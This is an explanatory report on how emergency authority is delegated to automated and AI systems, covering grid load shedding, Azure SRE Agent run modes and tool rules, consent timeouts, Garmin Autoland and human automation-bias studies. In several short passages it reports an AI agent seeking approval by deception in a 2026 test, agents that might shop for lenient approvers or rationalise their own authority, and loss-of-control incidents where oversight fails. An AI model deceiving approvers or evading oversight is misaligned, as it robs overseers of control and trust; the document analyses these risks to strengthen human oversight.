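Great Britain's scheme operated on 9 August 2019, when lightning struck a line in Cambridgeshire and the grid lost at least 2,000 megawatts (MW) of generation, about twice the backup it was holding. According to the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), a review by government, the regulator and industry, the frequency fell to 48.8 Hz. The first of the scheme's nine stages then cut about 900 MW of demand, disconnecting more than a million customers. Networks' *What can we learn from August 9th?* reports that this happened within 80 seconds of the strike. The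 frequency recovered within five minutes, and every customer had power again within 45 minutes.

The delegation achieved its main purpose, but some of the details settled in advance were wrong, and nobody could have corrected them during the 80 seconds. A network company in Scotland had set its equipment incorrectly and cut 22 MW at 48.8 Hz, although the rules required no cut there until 48.5 Hz. The scheme also disconnected two hospitals, a water treatment works and Newcastle airport. According to Drax's *Britain's Blackout*, the airport could have applied for protected status but had not. Afterwards the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee said that "essential service" still needed to be defined.

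### Slowing trains before an earthquake

An earthquake warning gives a railway seconds, or at best tens of seconds, to act. Sensors near the source detect the first, weaker waves, and the warning travels faster than the strong shaking that follows. BART, the San Francisco Bay Area railway, connects its trains to ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's warning system. When a warning arrives, trains automatically slow to 27 miles per hour to prevent derailments, according to BART's *October 16* (2025), an announcement of a drill.

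The automatic command is limited to slowing a train, which only delays passengers, and staff can reverse it by speeding up again. BART tests the system every three months with passengers on board. There is less evidence from real earthquakes. The system activated correctly for the magnitude 6.0 earthquake near Napa in 2014, but no trains were running at 3:20 in the morning.

ShakeAlert also sends warnings to phones. A false public warning does more harm than a false alarm that makes a train a little late, because it frightens people across a region and may make them slower to take cover next time. On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert warned the public of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. Phones received the message at 8:06 am, and USGS apologised online at 8:45, as SFist's *That 5.9M Earthquake Warning Out of Nevada Appears to Have Been Fake* (2025) reports.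 USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) attributes the false alert to a combination of issues.

The alert thresholds partly reflect this difference. Every smartphone in California gets a warning at magnitude 5.0 or above if the expected shaking is strong enough, while people who install the MyShake app get one at 4.5 or above. By installing the app, they have in effect agreed to more false or unimportant alarms, which is a rare case of affected people giving consent before an emergency.

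### AI agents that repair computer systems

Microsoft's Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent investigates faults in software that companies run on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and can fix them. Unlike a load-shedding relay, which has one response, the agent chooses among many. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* gives the example of a symptom that leads it to restart a program in one case and add computing capacity in another. A company that lets the agent handle an incident alone is therefore delegating a range of actions.

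The current version of Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes two settings, neither of which is a veto rule. Review mode is a consent rule, because the agent proposes a change to the company's Azure infrastructure and waits for an administrator to approve or deny it. In Autonomous mode, the agent makes the change at once and reports it.

A new agent starts in Review mode, but a new incident response plan, which tells the agent how to handle one type of incident, starts in Autonomous mode and overrides the agent's setting. In an earlier version of Microsoft's *Run modes*, plans started in Review and could not allow more autonomy than the agent's overall setting, which is now only a fallback. Microsoft still recommends Review for security alerts and for incidents in production (the systems customers use), so a company that accepts the default plan setting for a production incident goes against that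 advice. Microsoft also advises companies to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switch to Autonomous only where they always approve them.

Modes apply to types of incident. To sort single actions, an administrator writes rules for the agent's tools, as set out in Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*:

| Rule | In Review mode | In Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | Blocks the tool | Blocks the tool |
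| Allow | Runs the tool without asking | Runs the tool without asking |
| Ask | Waits for a person's approval | Approves automatically |

The software checks the rules in that order, so deny takes precedence over allow, and allow over ask. A company could overlook the bottom right cell, mark database changes as "ask", leave its incident plan on the default and never be asked for approval. To require consent for one dangerous action within an autonomous plan, the company needs a hook, which is a check written by an administrator that runs before the tool does. A hook can require a person's approval in either mode. It can also override a deny rule, but the software logs each override.

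Other gaps come from how the rules define an action. Review mode requires approval only for infrastructure actions, so the agent can send emails without asking unless another control stops it. A rule that denies deletions typed at the command line does not cover a Python script that deletes the same files. Losing the files would matter to the hospital whichever tool deleted them, so its administrators would have to list every way to delete them.

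Any user can add an allow rule for a single conversation. Microsoft suggests this as a temporary override for an on-call engineer, and it has the advantage of expiring when the conversation ends. But only administrators can approve a proposed change, so the rule appears to let a user who cannot approve an action remove the need for approval. Global deny rules still override it, so they are the safer way to block actions that nobody should authorise in a hurry.

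### A system that may not reject anyone

Humanitarian aid calls for a different division, because the people affected may lose food or money they need. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) presents a model for deciding which households get help first when there is not enough for everyone. Under its governing rule, the system may build a queue for human review but may not reject anyone on its own. Nowak argues that technology can change work quickly where a mistake leads to a wasted trip, but should do so slowly where a mistake leads to a person losing their aid.

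Past errors support this caution. Nowak cites a programme in Togo that used mobile phone data to rank households and, in its rural evaluation, missed 53% of those it was meant to reach. The EU's AI Act also classes as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential public assistance, and requires effective human oversight of them.

However, a low place in the queue can amount to an unstated rejection. If the money runs out after 10,000 households, the household in place 40,000 gets nothing, and perhaps no reviewer ever opens its file. The rule protects people only if reviewers also look at cases near the bottom and can move them up. Nowak has so far trained the model only on synthetic data, so no one knows how reviewers would treat its queue.

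### Who declares an emergency, and when it ends

Many policies give a system more authority in an emergency, so someone or something has to decide when the emergency has begun. If the system decides, a faulty sensor reading can expand its authority. Under European grid law, load-shedding relays react to a measured frequency and need no declaration, but broader measures, such as ordering power plants to change their output, need a decision by the grid operator. The European Commission requires the operator to take that decision when the grid meets the legal definition of an emergency state and no ordinary remedy is left, or when the operator's security analysis shows that the ordinary remedies need reinforcement.

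Delegated authority also needs a rule for when it ends, since a team that has grown used to wider powers has little reason to give them up. When a disturbance splits the European grid into separate parts, the operators in each part appoint one of themselves as "frequency leader". The others must stop manually activating their own reserves, and the leader manages those reserves for the whole part. The role passes to another operator if the group appoints one or if two parts rejoin under a new leader. It ends when the grid is whole again, the frequency is back in its standard range and the automatic controls have returned to normal.

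An expiry condition like this matches the actual situation better than a deadline, but somebody has to notice when it has been met. A deadline needs no such judgment, though it may fall in the middle of the crisis. An organisation can combine the two by letting the wider authority lapse after a few hours unless a named person renews it.

Emergencies that an AI system itself causes lack agreed triggers of this kind. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND, examined cases in which human oversight fails to constrain a general-purpose AI. They found no consistent approach to escalation in the AI industry's published safety frameworks, and no clear thresholds for when such an incident should start an emergency response. Delay is dangerous because containment may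 fail once the AI controls significant resources. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write well-defined escalation protocols and rehearse them. Participants in the exercises described in RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* also listed thresholds agreed in advance among their priorities.

*When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes eight criteria for escalation. It recommends escalating a few events, including a developer's loss of control over a model, before anyone has confirmed harm, because the time to intervene is short. As with earthquake warnings, acting this early means accepting some false alarms. China has begun with guidance for service providers. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that a national standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative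 AI services in September 2025.

### How much people can settle beforehand

Delegating authority in advance is based on the view that people judge better before an emergency than during one. Santoro defends this view in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?* He argues that late intervention is often too slow and inconsistent, and is subject to the biases and information gaps that the system was meant to correct. In his view, people should put their effort into deciding what counts as a risk, how to weigh competing aims and which limits the system may never cross.

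Santoro imagines a system that watches vehicles for threats. A white van means little by itself, but officers on the ground also notice odd driving, the place and the time. Santoro disagrees with the many who would conclude that the officers must therefore keep the decision. If such cues are systematic enough to guide officers, Santoro argues, designers can build them into the system, which will apply them more consistently than people under pressure.

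The reply covers only cues that someone has already recognised. Sharma and Pursiainen object that crises typically go beyond what designers modelled, and that a system in a truly new situation may do nothing, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. They acknowledge that stress narrows people's attention and adds to misjudgments, but they argue for keeping people involved because people can reinterpret a situation and improvise.

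The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 supports the objection but also shows a limit to it. Voltage rose too high and generators disconnected one after another. *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a report by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the first blackout of its kind in Europe. Automatic load shedding ran in both countries but could not stop the collapse, because it is designed to correct a shortage of power and the collapse began with excess voltage.

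Spain relied on controllers to switch by hand the shunt reactors that help hold voltage down. At 12:32 only about 58% of that capacity was connected, and the controllers had no time to connect the rest. The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco were lost 24 seconds after the first major loss of generation. ENTSO-E now recommends that defence plans cover fast voltage changes, which means preparing more of the response in advance.

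The objection is therefore strongest for crises that last long enough for people to work out what is happening. In a collapse that takes seconds, human judgment can only improve the plan for the next one. Some limits also work in situations that nobody foresaw. A cap of 10% per step limits load shedding whether the frequency falls because of lightning, a cyberattack or something new. Because lists can't cover every situation, a policy should also set a default for unlisted actions. Requiring consent is a reasonable default, since nobody has yet examined how much harm a mistake would do.

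### Four actions in a storm

Suppose that a regional grid company has two controllers, a duty manager and an AI system that can operate switches. A storm is bringing trees down on the lines. Before the season began, the company sorted four actions, using invented but plausible times:

| Action | Can the team undo it? | Consent window | Arrangement in a storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reroute power around a damaged line | Yes, in minutes | 1 minute | Autonomous action, with limits |
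| Cut off one district of 8,000 homes | Supply yes, some effects no | 5 minutes | Veto rule |
| Cut off a hospital | Supply yes, a death no | 15 minutes | Consent rule |
| Send a public evacuation alert | No | 2 hours | Advice only |

Rerouting keeps everyone supplied if it works. Sharma and Pursiainen would require approval for reconfiguring a network, and an error could overload a second line. The company therefore lets the system reroute without consent only if it calculates that every line will stay within its rated capacity, and at most ten times an hour. Any other rerouting needs a controller's consent.

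Cutting off the district can save an overloaded line that would otherwise fail. In calm weather, not cutting it off when needed would black out perhaps 2,000 homes, because neighbouring lines would take over most of the load. In the storm, with those lines down, it would black out 20,000. Suppose the overload alarm is right 70% of the time and the controllers 90%, waiting does no harm in itself, and each home counts equally. Under the loss model, a consent rule is then better in calm weather and a veto rule is better in the storm.

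The duty manager makes that switch by declaring a storm emergency, which the policy allows after ten line faults in an hour. The system can report the faults but cannot declare the emergency. The wider authority ends after four hours unless the manager renews it, or earlier if the neighbouring lines are back in service.

The hospital has backup generators, but the control room cannot see whether they have started. The system must therefore get the duty manager's consent before cutting the hospital's power, and the manager must telephone the hospital before giving it. If nobody answers, the system has to cut power elsewhere. This rule would not protect the hospital if an automatic relay could cut the same cable when the frequency fell, as happened to two hospitals in 2019. Engineers therefore have to check the hospital's connection before the storm and move the relay to another circuit if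 necessary.

The evacuation alert is under consideration because a pumping station has lost power and a low-lying district could flood in two hours. The system may draft a message and estimate the water level, but the civil protection authority makes the decision because it knows whether the roads are passable. Phones in California receive earthquake warnings without a person approving each one, because people have only seconds to take cover and doing so unnecessarily does little harm. A needless evacuation would send thousands of people onto the roads in a storm, and the authority has time to telephone the pumping station before deciding.

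## How a consent request works, and what silence means

In the grid company's storm plan, the system must get the duty manager's consent before it cuts off a hospital. It first has to notice the overload, check whether it may act alone and choose whom to ask. It then presents a proposal, waits, interprets the reply or the lack of one, acts or holds off, and records the result. The request can fail at any of these steps, often because of a setting somebody chose months earlier.

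### From alarm to request

Designers first decide how serious a problem must be before the system proposes anything. If the threshold is too high, requests arrive with little time left to consent, and if it is too low, people receive more requests than they can read. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, a guide to AI agents for industrial sites, adds that requests pile up when an agent waits longer for each reply than the interval between its checks. One fault can also set off many alarms, so the software should merge them into one request about the broken line instead of sending ten about the overloads it caused.

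Next, either the AI agent or a separate program has to check the proposed action against the policy. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate program that receives details of who wants to act, what the action is, what it affects and the circumstances. The program returns a decision and any obligations, such as obtaining human approval. The proposal comes from a company in the business, but the reasoning is sound, because an agent that checks its own authority may reason its way into treating a dangerous action as a minor one.

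HiveMQ lets administrators leave part of the decision about whether to request consent to the agent, for example by requiring a request only when the agent's confidence is below 0.85. The same language model produces both the plan and the confidence figure, so an overconfident model would skip the request in some of the cases where a person is most needed. Low confidence is a good reason to add a request, but the agent should still send every request the policy requires, however confident it is.

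### Who may say yes

A policy should assign consent decisions to a role, such as duty engineer, because a named person may be asleep or on holiday. It should also fix the order in which the system contacts people, because an agent that could choose its own approver might learn to ask the most lenient one or take a refused request to somebody else. After a refusal, the system should ask again only if it has new evidence.

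Requiring two people to approve makes it more likely that a necessary action never happens, even though it sounds safer. In the three-rule model's medication server example, a needless disconnection costs 2,000 and a missed one costs 100. Suppose the duty engineer and the night manager each answer in time with probability 0.6 and are right nine times out of ten, independently of each other. Each then approves a necessary disconnection with probability 0.54 and a needless one with probability 0.06. If both must approve, those probabilities fall to about 0.29 and 0.004.

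| Rule | Chance that a necessary disconnection happens | Chance that a needless one happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer alone decides | 54% | 6% | 53.4 |
| Both must approve | 29% | 0.4% | 64.5 |
| The manager decides if the engineer does not answer | 76% | 8% | 38.8 |
| Either may approve, even if the other refuses | 79% | 12% | 42.3 |
| Either may approve, unless the other refuses | 72% | 5% | 35.2 |

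With these numbers, the hospital does best to ask both people at once and let a refusal override an approval. After the first approval, the software must then wait until the other person answers or the time to respond runs out. If that delay is unacceptable, the policy can give one role the final say, which is faster but makes the other person only an adviser.

Requiring two approvals is the best of these rules when a needless disconnection costs between 8,100 and 72,900. Above the lower limit, a ban is better than one person's approval, and above the upper limit it is also better than two. This assumes the two people make independent mistakes. If they read the same misleading screen, the second approval adds much less.

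### What the approver sees

OpenClaw is an AI agent that can run commands on its user's computer. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, its approval request shows the command, the folder, the agent's identity, the location of the program and some details of the machine and policy. A programmer can use this to tell exactly what will run, but not why the agent is asking to run it or what will happen if the command doesn't run.

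HiveMQ's sample request for stopping a production line gives a reason, the failed quality measurement, and the agent's confidence. It lets the person approve, reject, or hold and send a technician first. People who can only answer yes or no may approve a poor plan because they have no way to choose a better one. Another sample, about changing an alarm threshold, includes the words "I adjusted the threshold", although the agent has not yet done so. A hurried reader might think it is too late to object.

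In both HiveMQ samples, everything the approver reads comes from the agent that wants approval. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a 2026 test in which an AI agent sought approval by deceptive means and a human reviewer caught it. In *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown*, Neely (2026) draws the lesson that approvers need context from a source other than the agent. Separate evidence also helps against honest errors, such as those caused by a faulty sensor.

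For the medication server, the night manager might see the following:

| What the manager needs | What the screen shows | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The action | Disconnect the medication server from the whole network | The exact command, as the permission program received it |
| Its effects | Two wards are giving out medicines now | The wards' own system |
| The evidence | Files are going to an unknown address | The security software and, separately, the firewall's log |
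| An alternative | Block outside connections only, so that wards keep access | A list that engineers wrote beforehand |
| The cost of waiting | About 200 patient records copied per minute | The security software's estimate |
| The deadline | Answer by 02:14, or the software will block outside connections only | The hospital's policy |

The manager can read this screen in under a minute, and can phone a ward if the second line looks wrong. A longer screen would show more evidence but take more of the consent window to read. Even with a good screen, the manager may decide wrongly, because people under pressure often miss errors.

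### What a yes covers

Consent can cover one action, a whole plan or a period of time. If restoring power to a town takes thirty switching operations, separate requests could keep a controller busy for half an hour. The controller could instead approve the plan once, on the condition that the system stops and asks again if any step has an unexpected result. Approval for a period, such as permission to reroute power for the next hour, is an advance delegation granted in a hurry, so it needs the same limits as one the company wrote before the storm.

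OpenClaw's users can answer a consent request with "allow once", "always allow" or "deny". "Always allow" adds the program to a standing list of permitted programs. That saves time on a routine task, but in an emergency a tired engineer could turn a decision about one incident into a permanent rule. An option to allow the program until the incident closes would be better for emergencies.

Consent should also lapse if the facts behind it change. OpenClaw does not run an approved file if its contents have changed since the request, and it does not create an approval unless it can identify exactly one file that the approval covers. This is meant to prevent someone from swapping the file after a person has approved it, though OpenClaw describes the check as best-effort and incomplete.

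Checking a file cannot detect a change in the outside world. Suppose a controller agrees to cut power to a district to relieve an overloaded line, and a minute later the line fails anyway. The command is unchanged, but carrying it out would now black out homes without any benefit. The request should therefore list the facts it depends on, and the system should recheck them immediately before acting. The list should include only facts that would change the controller's answer, because readings shift constantly in a storm and consent that depended on all of them would never last long enough to use.

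### Four meanings of silence

Someone who doesn't answer may be unconscious, busy, undecided or unaware of the request. The system usually cannot tell which, so the policy has to set a silence default, which is what happens if nobody answers within the consent window.

By default, an unanswered consent request stops the action. Magical's *Human intervention and review* describes how this works for AI agents that do office work. If nobody approves within 30 minutes, the action does not go ahead and the agent's run ends. OpenClaw also treats an unanswered request as a denial. In Microsoft's Defender security software, an analyst approves or rejects pending actions, which expire after a week. That gives analysts time to clear a backlog, but it doesn't protect against an intruder who needs only an hour.

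If nobody answers a consent request, stopping is the right default when a needless action would do more expected harm than a missed one. But designers have to specify whether the agent stops or the process it controls does. In HiveMQ's sample for the production line, the agent asks for permission to make an emergency stop and waits ten minutes. If nobody answers, it drops the request, and the line keeps running even though the product has failed its checks.

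**Hold in a safe state.** Some systems respond to silence by moving to a state in which waiting does less harm. International rules take this approach for automated lane keeping, which drives a car in slow motorway traffic. If the driver doesn't respond to a demand to take over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", usually a controlled stop. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand, but may begin at once after a severe failure. The UK government's *Assessment of ALKS against the Monitoring & Control Tests* (2021) calls this the final option, because a car that stops in its lane endangers the traffic behind it. Ten seconds may also be too short. IOTA, a British transport body, reports that some drivers in a government study took longer, and that even putting the lid on a pen could delay them.

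A state that is safe for one machine may not be safe for many at once. On 20 December 2025, the day of the King Air landing, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes send a person a request to confirm before they proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

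Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) describes taxis that froze and caused traffic jams. Some blocked one another, and Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that remote helpers may struggle to clear such a jam if they handle each car separately. Waymo had introduced confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. It has since given the cars more information about power failures so that they can proceed more decisively, which in effect lets them make some decisions without asking for consent.

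The system can **escalate** by making the alarm more urgent or asking somebody else. A pilot flying alone has no deputy to ask, so an optional system on the Cirrus SR20 light aircraft makes the alarm more urgent, according to the aircraft's handbook (Cirrus, 2014). If the pilot touches no controls on the instrument panel for a while, the system displays "ARE YOU ALERT?" The message appears sooner at higher altitudes, because thin air disables people faster. If the pilot doesn't respond within a minute, a stronger alert follows.

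Cirrus describes the remaining stages for the larger SR22. After another minute of silence, the system gives a warning. After one more minute, the aircraft descends by itself to 14,000 feet and later to 12,500, where Cirrus considers the pilot more likely to recover. Before the descent begins, the pilot can stop the sequence by turning a knob or pressing a key. After that, the pilot has to disconnect the autopilot. Escalation only postpones the decision about what silence means, so the last stage needs a default for when nobody responds. A hospital that asks three people in turn and gives each two minutes needs a consent window of at least six minutes.

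If nobody answers a consent request within five minutes, HiveMQ's default is to carry out the action as if a person had approved it. A request that works this way gives people a veto, even if it is labelled a request for approval. HiveMQ states that actions in its strictest category never run without approval, yet it also lists "continue" as the default for all categories and tells administrators to set "reject" for the strictest one. An administrator should therefore set "reject" explicitly for that category and test what happens when nobody answers. For night shifts, HiveMQ suggests a short wait followed by action, but only where an unapproved action would be tolerable.

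Autoland's automatic start works the same way. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's safety notice *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), the system allows two minutes for cancellation before it starts flying the aircraft.

Documented time limits vary enormously, and one proposal for lethal force would allow only five seconds.

| System | Time allowed | What happens if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
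| Microsoft's Defender | 1 week | The proposed action expires |
| Magical's office agents | 30 minutes | The action does not go ahead |
| HiveMQ's built-in default | 5 minutes | The agent acts |
| Cirrus's check for lack of oxygen | 3 minutes after the first message | The aircraft descends |
| Autoland's automatic start | 2 minutes | The aircraft flies to an airport and lands |
| Automated lane keeping | At least 10 seconds | The car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre |

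### The King Air over Colorado

Two Garmin systems acted in turn when the King Air lost cabin pressure. The first, Emergency Descent Mode, detects the loss and takes the aircraft down towards thicker air. If nobody switches it off, Autoland follows. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Emergency Autoland Overview* explains that Autoland first checks for a response from the pilot and activates if it gets none. Tracking data in AOPA's *King Air autolands in Colorado* show the aircraft turning north-east and descending from 23,000 feet to 18,000, which is consistent with this sequence.

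The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, did not say whether the pilots noticed the check and let the time run out, or were too busy with their masks. The pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current published its account.

The crew could have taken the aircraft back at any moment by pressing the red autopilot disconnect button on the control yoke, but they could not take back only part of the job. Another pilot in the area recorded one of them explaining that they could speak only on the emergency frequency, and someone else on the radio said they would have to cancel Autoland to switch frequencies. In AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), the operator says the crew left the system on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, did not know why the pressure had failed, and faced an all-or-nothing choice.

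Garmin had not designed Autoland to be used that way. The King Air's flight manual limits the system to emergencies in which the pilot is incapacitated, though American rules let a pilot in command depart from any rule as far as an emergency requires. Garmin had also persuaded regulators to accept lower reliability than they require of automatic landing systems on airliners. An aircraft that has lost its pilot will probably crash, so even an imperfect system improves its chances. But in this case the two pilots on board were conscious and could have flown the aircraft themselves.

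Autoland also cannot detect other aircraft, and it will not break off a landing if something is blocking the runway. The manual does not mention the second of these limits.

In *He Says, She Says*, flying instructors Joe and Deanna Casey debate the decision. Joe Casey, who has run thousands of training exercises on sudden pressure loss, finds that the pilots who cope best take hold of the controls first. He thinks this flight did not need saving and worries that others will learn to press buttons instead of flying. Deanna Casey thinks the crew made a correct decision, though not the only correct one. She expects future training to encourage conscious pilots to switch Autoland off so that they can choose the airport and talk to controllers.

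The default was right, because two minutes of silence after a loss of pressure is strong evidence that nobody can fly. The design worked less well once somebody could answer. Autoland kept announcing "pilot incapacitation", and ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland in 1st emergency use* (2025) quotes the FAA as saying that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control. Controllers at the destination treated the aircraft as one without a radio, cleared it to land on any runway and closed the airport to other traffic. A button that let the crew confirm they were conscious and take over the radio would have corrected the message while Autoland kept flying. Garmin told The Air Current that it would use what it learns from such activations to improve the system.

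### When the link is lost

If a storm cuts the line to the control room, a consent request won't reach the duty manager, so their silence is neither consent nor refusal. The system should require an automatic receipt from the manager's device so that it can tell an unanswered request from an undelivered one and try another route, such as a telephone.

Under a consent rule, a system that loses contact with the people who can approve an action should normally not take it. If losing contact gave the system more authority, an intruder could obtain that authority by cutting the connection. OpenClaw's sample configuration blocks the action when nobody is reachable. *OpenClaw Exec Approvals*, an independent guide from OpenClaw Playbook, lists two other settings. One allows only commands on a pre-approved list, and the other allows every command, which the guide says to use "with extreme caution".

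A veto rule needs more care, because a system that has lost its link cannot count people's silence as permission. The grid company should decide before the storm what its system may do if it loses contact. It might let the system keep rerouting power within the usual limits, but cut power to a district only if a line is about to fail and the controllers have approved that exact case in advance. Autoland is a justified exception because it is designed for emergencies in which no pilot is able to fly.

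Waiting can also use up something the system needs. If Autoland loses its GPS signal, the aircraft flies straight and does not try to land until the signal returns. This is sensible for a few minutes, but not when fuel is low. A lost-link rule therefore needs a time limit and an action to take when it expires. When contact returns, the system should report what it did, cancel any pending requests and send new ones, so that a late "yes" does not trigger an action that no longer makes sense.

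### Recording the answer

The record should contain what the approver saw, when the request arrived, who answered and what the system then did. It should also distinguish a refusal from a timeout. HiveMQ recommends rejecting an action when time runs out if the law requires a recorded human decision, because the record then shows a refusal. But nobody refused, and an auditor reading that entry would believe that a person had considered the case. OpenClaw gives the timeout as the reason for the denial, which is more accurate. A hospital where half the "refusals" are really unanswered requests needs more staff at night, but it can find that out only if the log separates the two.

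## Whether people can give informed consent under pressure

Consent is informed if the person knows what the system is about to do and would notice if that differed from what the situation requires. A log can show that a manager approved a request and when, but not whether the manager understood it. Researchers usually test understanding by hiding a mistake in a proposal and counting how many people catch it.

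### Pilots who let the wrong action proceed

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents, each containing a different conflict. During each descent, air traffic control sent clearances, which are instructions such as a new altitude or route. The pilots had to judge how the automation proposed to respond to each clearance, and could refuse or step in.

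Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, had earlier defined two types of conflict. In a *goal conflict*, the instruction is flawed. It may break a regulation or be impossible to follow, such as an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an *implementation conflict*, the instruction is sound, but the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or does the job in an unwanted way.

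The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They did worst on implementation conflicts, particularly when the automation did more than they expected.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) gives an example of such an extra action. When a pilot selects a different runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude restrictions for the approach, because a change of runway often means landing in the opposite direction. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, controllers still expect the aircraft to follow those restrictions. A pilot who confirms that the computer has the right runway has no reason to look for a deletion.

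Olson and Sarter attribute the errors to poor feedback from the automation and to pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. People check for the effects they expect, so they tend to miss others. An engineer who approves disconnecting a server might confirm that the server is offline without noticing that the software also cancelled its nightly backup.

Automation that saves people effort can make this worse. Olson describes a 1999 simulator study of a system that loaded clearances into the flight computer automatically. Pilots who used it knew less about the state of the aircraft and were less likely to notice when they were told to descend to an altitude above their own. When the aircraft climbed, they reacted late or tried to fix the autopilot, which they presumed was faulty. Entering the altitude by hand probably led pilots to compare it with their own. A one-click consent button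 removes the same opportunity to notice a mistake.

Olson (1999) found in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* that pilots' low trust in the automation contributed to poor detection, as did their high trust in air traffic control. One might expect distrustful people to check more carefully, so perhaps the pilots who distrusted the automation also understood it less well.

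These pilots used 1990s displays, and modern ones may give better feedback. But the pilots faced eight conflicts in eight descents, which should have made them more alert than a crew that faces one in a thousand flights.

### Controllers who could not find the right moment

Someone with a veto can fail to use it even while paying full attention. One simulated incident in Dekker and Woods's experiment shows how air traffic controllers ended up in a double bind between stepping in too early and stepping in too late.

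Two streams of traffic were crossing when one aircraft lost its radio and possibly its altitude reporting, just after it had announced a climb. Four controllers, a flight dispatcher and a pilot discussed what to do, with no hard time limit. They could not agree on where the silent aircraft would go. One controller wanted to take control of all the incoming traffic immediately, and another predicted "a mad scramble". If every pilot announced each move in advance, the messages would overwhelm the controllers. Directing only the nearest aircraft would mix them with self-directed traffic, which might make a collision more likely. A general warning would contain little information because nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. Eventually, one controller asked whether they had to act at all.

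The controllers had to decide when to step in, how many aircraft to take over and how much freedom to leave the pilots. These decisions depended on one another. Early on, nobody could tell which aircraft the problem would affect, so an intervention had to cover many of them. Later, the controllers had time to instruct only a few, but these needed detailed orders.

A veto rule has the same weakness if stopping an action requires a better plan. Suppose the grid company's system announces that it will cut power to a district in five minutes. The controller suspects that the overload reading is wrong but cannot prove it. If the reading is right, a veto leaves the controller with an overloaded line and less time to relieve it. Letting the countdown run out may be the most sensible choice, even though an auditor would find it hard to tell from inattention.

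Experience may not help much. Dekker and Woods suggest that after a narrow escape, controllers tend to step in earlier the next time. But stepping in early removes the evidence of whether it was necessary, so controllers may go back to waiting longer until they have another scare. Dekker and Woods based this on conversations with practitioners and did not measure it. The experiment itself was small and used static radar pictures. However, participants could talk for as long as they liked, so lack of time cannot explain their difficulty, and real controllers would have less time.

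### Following automation that is wrong

People show automation bias when they accept a wrong output without enough checking, or when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Olson cites a study in which pilots often followed risky suggestions from a flight-planning aid that did not account for where a storm was heading. Two older experiments outside the cockpit tested how far people would follow a machine when their own safety seemed to be at stake.

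In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had volunteers interact with a guide robot and then staged a fire with artificial smoke and alarms. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half had seen it perform poorly a few minutes earlier.

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a project with 42 volunteers in all, most of them students. On the way to a conference room, the unreliable version of the robot had entered the wrong room and driven in a circle twice. During the staged fire, it pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway the volunteers had come in through. The volunteers questioned the robot only if it made obvious errors during the fire, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

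The volunteers may have assumed that a university would not put them in real danger. Georgia Tech Research Institute reports that in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The researchers suggest that time pressure made the robot seem like an authority figure.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) covers three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes before the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but neither the reminders nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented the crashes. These drivers saw the object but did not realise in time that they had to act. Like a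 steering-wheel sensor, a consent screen that records whether someone opened a request and scrolled to the end can detect that the person is present but cannot show whether they understand.

Supervising newer automation can still delay people's responses to hazards. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) used a simulator to compare driving with supervising a car that steered and controlled its own speed. Supervisors began to respond to hazards significantly later than drivers, with less time left before a collision. Most people anticipated the hazards when they were driving.

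Conversational AI may encourage similar passivity. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* reports that two academics at Wharton coined the term "cognitive surrender" for when people adopt an AI's judgment as their own.

For *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues interviewed 25 American ambulance and emergency clinicians. Interviews can show what clinicians fear but not how often they would approve bad advice. The experiments reviewed in the paper are more informative on that point. People rely more on an AI's suggestions if they had little time to observe the case beforehand, and follow them less blindly if they have enough time to decide afterwards. Emergencies tend to shorten both the time to observe and the time to decide.

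### How often people approve an AI agent's requests

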